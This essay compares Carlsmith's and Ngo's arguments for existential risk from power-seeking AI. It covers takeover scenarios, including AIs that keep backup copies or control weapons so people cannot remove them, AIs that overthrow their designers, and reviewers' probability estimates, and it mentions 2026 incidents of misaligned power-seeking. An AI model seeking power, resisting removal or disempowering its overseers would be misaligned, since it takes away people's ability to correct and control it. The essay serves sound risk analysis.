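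In discussing resistance, Kulveit and colleagues say they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, and they think AI-run security forces could stop protests before they had any effect. This explains why resistance might fail late in the process, but it is less convincing about the early years, when states would still need their citizens. Without some misalignment, the case that most people could lose power is considerably stronger than the case that everyone would.

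### Bargains with AIs that people can't remove

People might also discover that an AI has seized power and be unable to take it back without doing unacceptable harm. In one of Carlsmith's examples, the AI has so many backup copies that destroying them all would mean shutting down the internet or scrapping every computer. In the other, it controls weapons that would make further conflict ruinous. People might then strike a bargain with it, or limit its influence to a contained area.

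Carlsmith doesn't analyse these "somewhat strange" scenarios in depth, but he thinks the situation would already be dire and doubts that a bargain would last. An AI that had long-term goals and had already seized power would still have reason to want more, and it would continue to have chances to get it. Even a 1 percent chance of collapse each year would leave a bargain with only about a 37 percent chance of surviving a century.

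This reasoning depends on the AI having long-term goals. Ngo's premise 2 requires such goals but Carlsmith's definition of an APS system doesn't, so a lasting bargain looks less likely on Ngo's assumptions. Rival countries do keep the peace with enemies they can't safely defeat, but this works best while neither side gets far ahead. A superintelligent AI that kept improving would be much harder to hold to a deal.

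A lasting bargain would make Carlsmith's premise 5 false, because people would keep some power. Its effect on Ngo's premise 4 is less clear, because "control of humanity's future" could mean complete control or only more influence than anyone else has. His warning that humanity might become the second most powerful "species" suggests the weaker reading, since the second most powerful species may still have some say. The two premises can also differ because Carlsmith's has a 2070 deadline. If people struck a bargain in 2060 and lost all their power in 2090, his premise 5 would be false, but Ngo's premise 4 would be true.

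### What makes disempowerment an existential catastrophe

Carlsmith's premise 6 is that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Whether this is true depends on what "existential catastrophe" means. Carlsmith loosely follows Ord, who defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which could happen without human extinction.

Carlsmith explains that Ord includes in "humanity" any new kinds of moral agent that people create. If AIs became moral agents and flourished, disempowering biological humans might therefore not destroy humanity's potential.

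Ord also deliberately leaves open how to measure potential. One method measures it by the best future still available. Suppose that future is worth 100 and AIs then take over. They could still create it, but they will almost certainly create one worth 2. By this measure, the takeover destroys no potential. Carlsmith objects that the good future is then "open" only in the sense that it is open to him to jump out of a window, which he could do but won't.

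Another method uses the expected value of the future, which weights the value of each possible future by its probability. This captures the loss in the example, but oddly, learning that the universe was much smaller than people had thought could then count as an existential catastrophe, because it would lower the expected value. Carlsmith doesn't settle the question and lets readers substitute a definition they prefer.

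### Could the AIs build something good?

A reader who expects AIs to use their power well can accept Carlsmith's first five premises and reject the sixth. Carlsmith rejects one reason for such optimism, the idea that sufficiently intelligent beings will discover what is right and act on it. If developers program an AI to lose at chess, greater intelligence won't make it try to win, or to reduce poverty, even after it learns what people mean by "good".

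Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The thesis concerns only what is possible in principle, so intelligence and certain goals could still tend to go together in practice.

Intelligent agents might also converge on cooperation because it benefits them. Carlsmith finds this harder to evaluate, but he is little reassured, given the atrocities that intelligent, strategic humans have committed. The benefits of cooperating also depend on how powerful the other side is, so he thinks it would be unwise to rely on them once AIs were much more powerful than people.

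He gives only a sentence to the remaining reasons for optimism, which are that the AIs might be conscious, feel pleasure, satisfy their own preferences or be partly aligned with human values. These possibilities seem the most serious challenge to premise 6, because a civilisation of happy AIs could be worth a great deal even if it ignored people. But it would defeat the premise only if it were worth a large part of what people could otherwise have achieved. A future with a tenth of the possible value would still be a drastic loss, even though it would contain much that was good.

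Carlsmith takes the interests of AIs seriously, since they may be moral patients (beings whose welfare matters for its own sake) and may have just claims to political rights. He says people have very little idea how to tell which AIs these are. But some beings whose welfare matters will harm others to gain power, so being a moral patient doesn't make an AI safe to put in control.

Carlsmith repeatedly stresses that he is concerned with *unintended* disempowerment. Sharing power with AIs, especially conscious and cooperative ones, may ultimately be right, but he wants people to choose it knowingly. This is a strong reason to prevent a takeover, but a weaker reason to call one an existential catastrophe, which by his definition depends on how much value the future loses. AIs could wrong people by taking over and still create a good future. For premise 6, the lack of intention matters mainly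 as evidence about how good the future would be, because if nobody chose what the AIs would value, a good outcome would be largely a matter of luck. Carlsmith's credence in the premise is 95 percent, though he says he hadn't thought about it very much.

### Compared with what?

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) reports that researchers tend to regard an AI takeover as an ethical catastrophe. It finds this view particularly plausible if the takeover ends humanity's control over its future, leaves no one able to lead a flourishing life, or causes extinction. A takeover is harder to judge if people lose control but go on flourishing.

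How bad that would be depends on what people would have done with control. The same paper warns that if AGI obeys its human controllers, they will have unparalleled power, which plausibly no human can be trusted with. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) similarly argues that giving human values more influence improves the future only if those values belong to the right people or represent broad interests. If the alternative to rule by AI were a permanent human tyranny, a takeover would destroy much less value.

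Davidson goes further and argues that it could be a grave mistake *not* to hand control to aligned AIs, because people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. Kulveit and colleagues consider losing control an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fall, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards goals it chooses. Better evidence about AI may not resolve this disagreement, which is partly about whether self-government has value beyond its results.

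### Does Ngo assume premise 6?

None of Ngo's numbered premises is about whether control by AIs would be a catastrophe. *AGI safety from first principles* warns that humanity could lose the ability to create a worthwhile future. This comes close to an answer, but read strictly, it doesn't rule out AIs creating such a future instead.

Ngo's premise 3 excludes most benign successors by specifying that the AIs will aim at outcomes people consider undesirable. Carlsmith can't exclude them this way, because he calls behaviour misaligned when the designers didn't intend it. For example, a dictator's engineers might build an AI to keep him in power, but a flaw in its objectives might lead it to overthrow him, disarm every government and run the world much as most people would like. Its power-seeking would be misaligned in Carlsmith's sense, so his first five premises could all be true and his argument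 would fail only at premise 6. Ngo's argument would fail at premise 3, because the AI's goals wouldn't conflict with what people want.

| Outcome | Four-premise argument | Six-premise argument |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient AIs gradually replace people in every important role | Fails at N3 | Fails at C4, if not earlier |
| People and misaligned AIs share power for good | Unclear at N4 | Fails at C5 |
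| An AI takes over against its designers' wishes and does what most people want | Fails at N3 | Fails at C6 |
| AIs with slightly flawed goals take over and build a nearly ideal future | All four premises can be true | Fails at C6 |

In the last row, Ngo does need something like premise 6. In Thorstad's example, an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have goals undesirable by human standards, yet its rule might do very little harm to the future. To get from AI control to existential catastrophe, Ngo has to assume that the AIs' goals would be bad enough to destroy most of the future's potential value, and that human standards are a good enough guide to what is valuable.

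## The 5 percent estimate: carrying probabilities from six premises to four

In April 2021 Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a credence, his subjective probability that the premise is true if the earlier ones are. Multiplying the six credences gives his probability that all six premises hold by 2070.

| Premise | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| C1: APS systems become feasible | 65% | 65% |
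| C2: strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| C3: safe systems much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 40% | 20.8% |
| C4: high-impact power-seeking | 65% | 13.5% |
| C5: permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| C6: disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Premises 3 and 5 lower the estimate most, since each removes 60 percent of the remaining probability. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't satisfy every premise, though he calls this adjustment "especially unprincipled".

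Carlsmith doesn't think the premises are precise enough for a prediction market, and he wants readers not to rely heavily on the numbers. When he tried low-end and high-end estimates for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 0.1 percent to about 40 percent. His central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind.

The range is so wide because changes to the premises' credences compound when the credences are multiplied. A credence of 32 percent in each of the six premises would give a product of 0.1 percent, 61 percent would give 5 percent, and 86 percent would give 40 percent. Few people could say with any confidence whether a claim about AI in 2060 deserves a credence of 61 or 86 percent.

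Carlsmith also tried to allow for two doubts about his own judgement. His scenario felt like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that visions of this type are usually wrong. He had also talked about AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues who were already worried about it.

By May 2022 his total had risen above 10 percent. He published no new credences for the separate premises, but even if he had become certain of premises 1 and 2, his old credences for the other four would multiply to only 9.9 percent. So he had probably raised his credence in a later premise, or become more worried about scenarios that the six premises leave out.

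The same calculation can roughly update the 2021 estimate. AI progress since then makes it very likely that APS systems will be feasible well before 2070, and demand for AI that can plan is plainly strong. Treating both premises as certain and keeping Carlsmith's other credences gives about 10 percent. But keeping them is questionable, because he chose 40 percent for premise 3 partly on the grounds that "50 years is a long time" to make progress on alignment. If APS systems arrive in the 2030s, researchers will have had far less time than he allowed for.

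### Sorting the six credences under Ngo's premises

Ngo ranked his premises instead of giving them numbers. In the same notation as Carlsmith's, the order in *AGI safety from first principles* is:

P(1) ≥ P(4 | 1–3) ≥ P(3 | 1–2) ≥ P(2 | 1)

If Ngo were ranking the premises without these conditions, premise 4 would have to come last, because it is about the misaligned agents that the first three premises describe.

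On the simplest match between the two arguments, Carlsmith's premise 1 already covers some of Ngo's premise 2, because planning is part of what makes a system APS. That leaves only Carlsmith's 80 percent for incentives to assign to Ngo's premise 2.

| Ngo's premise | Carlsmith's premises | Combined credence | Place in Carlsmith's order | Place in Ngo's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1: much more intelligent AIs | C1 | 65% | 2nd | 1st |
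| N2: agents with large-scale goals | C2 | 80% | 1st | 4th |
| N3: misaligned goals | C3 | 40% | 3rd | 3rd |
| N4: AIs gain control | C4 and C5 | 65% × 40% = 26% | 4th | 2nd |
| No counterpart | C6 | 95% | | |

Carlsmith's four combined credences multiply to 5.4 percent, and including the remaining 95 percent credence returns the original 5.1 percent. Ngo and Carlsmith agree on which premise is more likely in only two of the six possible pairs. The premise Ngo considers least likely has the highest of Carlsmith's combined credences.

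It would be a mistake to conclude that they see the world very differently. Most of the clash comes from what each premise contains.

Carlsmith gives 80 percent to his second premise, that there will be strong incentives to build systems that plan, whatever their time horizon. Ngo's second premise requires that the agents exist and have large-scale goals. Carlsmith's doubts about long-term goals lower his credence in his third premise rather than his second.

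Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that, where APS systems are feasible and the incentives are strong, there is a 60 percent chance that the systems people build have large-scale goals. Suppose also that Carlsmith's premise 3 has a 60 percent chance of being true if they do and a 10 percent chance if they don't. The average is still his 40 percent:

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40

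If we move the question of large-scale goals to premise 2, where Ngo puts it, premise 2 has a probability of 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 percent, and premise 3 has a probability of 60 percent. Premise 3 is then more likely than premise 2, as Ngo thinks it is, even though the underlying judgments haven't changed.

Premise 4 differs even more. Carlsmith gives his premise 4 a 35 percent chance of being false, mainly because people may respond well to warning shots, the AIs may have limited abilities or short time horizons, and everyone involved will want to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. Ngo's premises 1 and 2 already rule out weak and short-sighted AIs, and he sets aside any concerted effort at prevention. By his premise 4 he has also assumed that misaligned agents exist, whereas Carlsmith claims in premise 3 only that they would be easier to build than safe ones. Ordinary caution, such as a company's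 fear of lawsuits, is the only reason for doubt that clearly applies to both arguments.

The low capability threshold alone could explain much of the gap. If AI had a 50 percent chance of becoming superintelligent by 2070, given Carlsmith's first three premises, his 26 percent could be an average of 45 percent with superintelligence and 7 percent without it. Ngo's premise 4 would correspond to the 45 percent figure.

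For premise 1, the main difference is the 2070 deadline, since Carlsmith says that later dates would raise his numbers.

Ngo and Carlsmith may still have a real disagreement. For example, Ngo seems less sure than Carlsmith that powerful AI will act as an agent. But we can't tell how large the disagreement is from Ngo's ranking of his premises. Credences of 95, 90, 85 and 80 percent for premises 1, 4, 3 and 2 would fit that ranking and multiply to 58 percent. Credences of 60, 50, 40 and 30 percent would fit it too, but they multiply to less than 4 percent.

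Carlsmith's total also doesn't work as an estimate of how likely Ngo's conclusion is. Removing the deadline and the concerted effort would raise it, while requiring superintelligence and large-scale goals would lower it. His credences don't show which effect is larger.

### Shorter versions of the argument

Carlsmith himself compressed the argument to three premises in an appendix: APS systems become feasible (65 percent), safe ones are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones (35 percent), and deployed unsafe systems disempower people on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe (20 percent). Multiplying these probabilities gives 4.6 percent.

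The premise about incentives disappears from this list but still affects the numbers. Carlsmith explains that he lowered the 40 percent for alignment difficulty to 35 because it no longer assumes strong incentives, and without them fewer unsafe systems would be tempting enough to deploy. One can work out what he must think about that case. If *x* is the chance that premise 3 is true without strong incentives, then

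0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2*x* = 0.35

which makes *x* 15 percent. So the short version keeps some catastrophes that the long version excludes, such as one caused by an AI that somebody built out of curiosity.

The short version can't be less likely than the long one, because its three premises are all true whenever all six of the long version's are. Yet its total is 4.6 percent, against 5.1 percent for the long version. Carlsmith's credences are all multiples of five percent, which is enough to explain the half-point discrepancy, and he says that small differences are noise. He also doubts that the exercise did much to remove bias, because he was used to thinking in terms of six premises.

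Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, divides the argument into four parts without assigning probabilities. An appendix matches these parts to Carlsmith's premises but lists none beside the incentives premise. Hadshar's first part is that the relevant AI systems *will be developed* in the not-too-distant future, and if that is true, the argument doesn't need a premise about why. Ngo's premise 1 makes the incentives premise unnecessary in the same way.

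Simply deleting the incentives premise from Carlsmith's multiplication would raise his total from 5.1 to 6.4 percent. That would be an error, because his 40 percent for premise 3 assumes the incentives are there. Hadshar's first part has to absorb the 80 percent instead:

| Hadshar's part | Carlsmith's premises | Combined credence |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions: capable, goal-directed AI that understands its situation | C1 and C2 | 52% |
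| Misalignment: some capable systems develop misaligned goals | C3 | 40% |
| Power-seeking: some of those systems seek power | C4 | 65% |
| Existential consequences: disempowerment, which is a catastrophe | C5 and C6 | 38% |

Power-seeking is now the most likely part. In Ngo's arrangement, the same 65 percent belonged to the least likely premise, because that premise also included disempowerment. So how the premises rank by confidence depends partly on how much an author includes in each one.

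Some of these matches are as loose as Ngo's. Hadshar describes goal-directed systems as pursuing goals consistently over long periods, which is closer to Ngo's premise 2 than to anything in Carlsmith's definition. The misalignment part is a prediction about what goals some AIs will have, so Carlsmith's 40 percent, which is for a comparison of difficulty, is probably much too low for it. Hadshar concluded that the evidence didn't justify great confidence either that the existential risk from misaligned power-seeking is large or that there is none. This was partly because there were no public examples of misaligned power-seeking in 2023. It is harder to claim that there are none after the Mythos 5 incidents of 2026.

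### What other people put in

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review Carlsmith's report and give their own credences. Carlsmith published twelve of these reviews, two of them anonymous, in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), which he continued adding to until 2023. An economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later gave nearly the same survey to 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. Carlsmith (2023) reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The superforecasters first answered alone, then challenged each other's views on a shared platform, and made their final updates in May 2023.

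All figures in the table are percentages. The last column gives each person's overall estimate, which need not equal the product of the other six figures. The superforecasters' figures are medians.

| | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 | C6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
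| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Nate Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | over 77 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none | 2 |
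| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99 | 50 | none | over 80 | under 1 | under 0.1 | under 0.001 |
| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |

The highest overall estimate is nearly four million times the lowest. Much of this gap comes from two of Thorstad's answers, 0.1 percent for premise 3 and 0.5 percent for premise 5, which together lower his total by a factor of 200,000. The median reviewer's estimate is between 2 and 3.5 percent, a little below Carlsmith's.

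Wallace and the anonymous software engineer both ended up at 2 percent, but for opposite reasons. The engineer thought APS systems would almost certainly be feasible by 2070 and that warning shots would lead people to prevent high-impact failures. Wallace gave APS systems only a 10 percent chance of being feasible by then, but thought they would probably be disastrous if they were dangerous and people deployed them.

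The timeline estimates are the most dated part of the table. If APS systems were certain to be feasible by 2070 and everyone's other answers stayed the same, Aschenbrenner's overall estimate would rise only to about 2 percent and Garfinkel's to a little over 1 percent, both still below the 7.9 percent that Carlsmith's credences would give. Wallace's would rise to about 17 percent, more than double Carlsmith's. Wallace might not keep his other answers the same, though, because he suspected that people will learn how to make APS systems only by coming to understand AI goals. If the systems arrive without that understanding, his reasons for optimism about alignment would be weaker, and his total should be even higher.

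The reviewers' answers also help explain the clash with Ngo. Eleven reviewers gave enough answers to sort under his four premises, and none ends up with his order of 1, 4, 3, 2. For seven, including Soares and Garfinkel, premise 2 is the most likely, as it is for Carlsmith, even though these reviewers disagree about nearly everything else in the table. The clash probably arises because "strong incentives" is an easier claim to believe than "agents with large-scale goals." It is much less plausible that Ngo saw something about agency that all eleven missed.

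### The superforecasters' optimism about recovery

The superforecasters' medians give a 42 percent chance that Carlsmith's first three premises all hold, twice his 21 percent. But the superforecasters were far more optimistic than he was about the last three premises, for which their medians multiply to 0.5 percent and his credences to 25 percent.

In Ngo's terms, most of this disagreement is about premise 4. Sorting the superforecasters' answers the same way gives about a 1 percent chance that AIs gain control, compared with Carlsmith's 26 percent. The superforecasters see a good chance of dangerous systems, some chance of a trillion dollars of damage, and almost no chance that people fail to recover.

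Carlsmith revised his view somewhat toward the superforecasters', but not heavily, and gave no new overall estimate. Their written arguments hadn't moved him much, and he already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future, where they have less of a track record. He was also less inclined to defer to them on premise 6, which they put at 40 percent, because he sees it as largely a matter of ethics.

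He concedes that the superforecasters' lower numbers have to make him at least a little less worried, since higher numbers would have made him more worried.

Some of the superforecasters' other answers are hard to reconcile. They gave a 40 percent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 but an 80 percent chance of APS systems. APS is the lower threshold, though Carlsmith wonders whether it is low enough to explain a gap that size. They also gave a 6 percent chance that AGI, if it arrived by 2070, would escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. The extra 130 years and the assumption that AGI arrives may explain much of the difference between that figure and their 1 percent estimate.

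Their overall estimate of 1 percent is also about five times the product of their medians for the six premises, which is roughly 0.2 percent. The gap could be a by-product of using medians rather than evidence that splitting up an argument lowers the answer. Such a gap can appear even when no one has made a mistake. Suppose three people judge two premises. One gives them probabilities of 20 and 90 percent, another 90 and 20, and the third 20 and 20. The median for each premise is 20 percent, and multiplying the two medians gives 4 percent. But multiplying each person's own probabilities gives 18, 18 and 4 percent, with a median of 18.

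### Does splitting an argument make it look less likely?

Critics say Carlsmith's method commits the multiple-stage fallacy. The fallacy is to break a claim into many steps, give each a moderate probability, and multiply them into a small probability that depends more on the number of steps than on the evidence. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI, makes this charge in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021).

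People who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to assign probabilities near 50 percent. Multiplying six such probabilities gives about 1.6 percent, and multiplying three gives 12.5 percent. Soares points out that Carlsmith's 5 percent falls between these results, and worries that the number mostly reflects the method.

He thinks the error comes from not properly imagining that the earlier premises have come true. If the first few have, they probably share a cause, which should make the rest look much more likely. He gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who underrated Donald Trump's chance of winning a presidential nomination by treating it as a series of stages. A candidate who has survived several stages is probably better at campaigning than the forecaster assumed.

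An artificial case shows the size of the effect. Suppose there is an even chance that the world is bad at handling new technology. If it is bad, each of three steps towards a disaster has a 90 percent chance of happening, and if it is good, each has a 10 percent chance. Before anything happens, each step looks like 50 percent, and 0.5³ is 12.5 percent. But the true chance of all three is

0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5 percent

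The correct credences are 50 percent for the first step, 82 percent for the second given the first, and 89 percent for the third given the first two. Someone who enters 50 percent for all three gets about a third of the correct overall probability, even though 50 percent is a good estimate for each step on its own.

Carlsmith had listed this bias in his report, along with people's reluctance to give any premise a very high probability. He replies that using fewer premises can also bias the estimate, because it can hide how many separate things have to go wrong. Some claims do need many steps. In his exchange with Soares, he gives the example of someone who wins the lottery and shortly afterwards, on New Year's Day, gets struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Treating this as a single claim is no reason to give it a higher probability.

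Carlsmith accepts that common causes matter, and would like to turn any he can identify into premises. But he doubts that one cause links all his premises. For instance, how hard alignment is seems to have little to do with how soon AI arrives or how well governments respond. The main link he sees is that people like Eliezer Yudkowsky might be right about AI in general, which would make several premises more likely at once. He had also been considering a higher credence for premise 5, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds with full disempowerment may overlap more than he had allowed.

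### Survival as the thing that needs explaining

Soares and Lifland also object to making catastrophe, rather than survival, depend on every condition being met. In Carlsmith's argument, a catastrophe requires all six premises to be true, so people survive if any one is false. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts this with Soares's later view, in which any one of several conditions is enough to cause a catastrophe.

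Carlsmith had tried rewording his premises positively, as six ways in which things might turn out fine, and got a 95 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares says this doesn't help, because survival still needs only one of the six. He offers a different argument, in which survival requires that humanity has at least 20 years to prepare, that alignment is fairly easy, and that researchers take it seriously and are competent. Someone trying to be sensibly uncertain might give these conditions 50, 75 and 60 percent, which makes survival only 22.5 percent likely. Soares says these aren't his own numbers. He wants to show that the same cautious habit produces optimism or pessimism depending on whether catastrophe or survival requires all the conditions to hold.

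Carlsmith finds the example helpful but thinks its conclusion depends on whether survival requires all three conditions. A mediocre research community might still solve an easy problem. If people had even a 20 percent chance of surviving when at least one condition failed, their total chance would rise from 22.5 to 38 percent.

Lifland compares the problem to a strategy board game, where good players aim for positions from which they are likely to win. The equivalent for AI would be a stable state in which no company or country will deploy a system that disempowers humanity. He thinks Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask how likely one particular AI is to take over, and so underestimate how hard it is to restrain everyone who could build one. Given that difficulty, very high credences may be justified, but people avoid them because they feel overconfident.

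Carlsmith agrees that such a state is important and that his report could have stressed it more. But he resists estimating the chance of a good future overall, because that would bring in human misuse of AI and many other risks his argument isn't about. This reply doesn't answer Lifland's narrower point, because one can ask what would have to be true for nobody to deploy a dangerous system without asking whether the future would be good.

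Ngo's argument also needs every premise to be true, but it has four premises instead of six, so the same habit would lower the probability of its conclusion less. A reader who gave every premise in both arguments a probability of 50 percent would get 6.3 percent for Ngo's conclusion and 1.6 percent for Carlsmith's, and would think Ngo's four times as likely without having considered any reasons for either.

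### How much of the disagreement comes from the method?

Carlsmith calls his total a lower bound. That holds if his six credences are right, but the risk could be lower if they are too high. He also told Soares that he didn't think the routes to catastrophe his premises leave out made up anything close to half of the risk. Even if they made up half, the 2021 total would only double, to about 10 percent.

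The format seems to explain only a small part of Soares's dispute with Carlsmith. Soares gets 77 percent with three premises and 69 percent with six, so he and Carlsmith are still 64 percentage points apart when both use the same six premises. Lifland, who shares many of Soares's complaints about the format, still got 30 percent using it.

Soares and Carlsmith differ mostly in how they expect people to behave. Soares thinks things will go wrong even if alignment is only moderately hard, because there will be little time between the first sufficiently capable AI and someone deploying a dangerous one. Carlsmith expects years of useful work on systems dangerous enough to learn from.

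They disagree about warning shots in much the same way. Soares calls the coronavirus a $10 trillion warning about pandemics and predicts that governments still won't ban the riskiest research on viruses. Carlsmith finds this example fairly compelling, but notes that people reacted strongly to much smaller nuclear accidents. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he can readily imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb each other's computing centres. Soares grants that such a disaster might provoke such a response, but he doesn't expect one, because he thinks an AI able to do that much harm could probably kill everyone.

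The format matters more for Kokotajlo. His six credences multiply to 44 percent, but his overall estimate is 65 percent. In a comment on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he attributes the difference partly to the multiple-stage fallacy. The 21-point gap is about four times Carlsmith's estimate, but much smaller than the difference between Kokotajlo's product and Carlsmith's.
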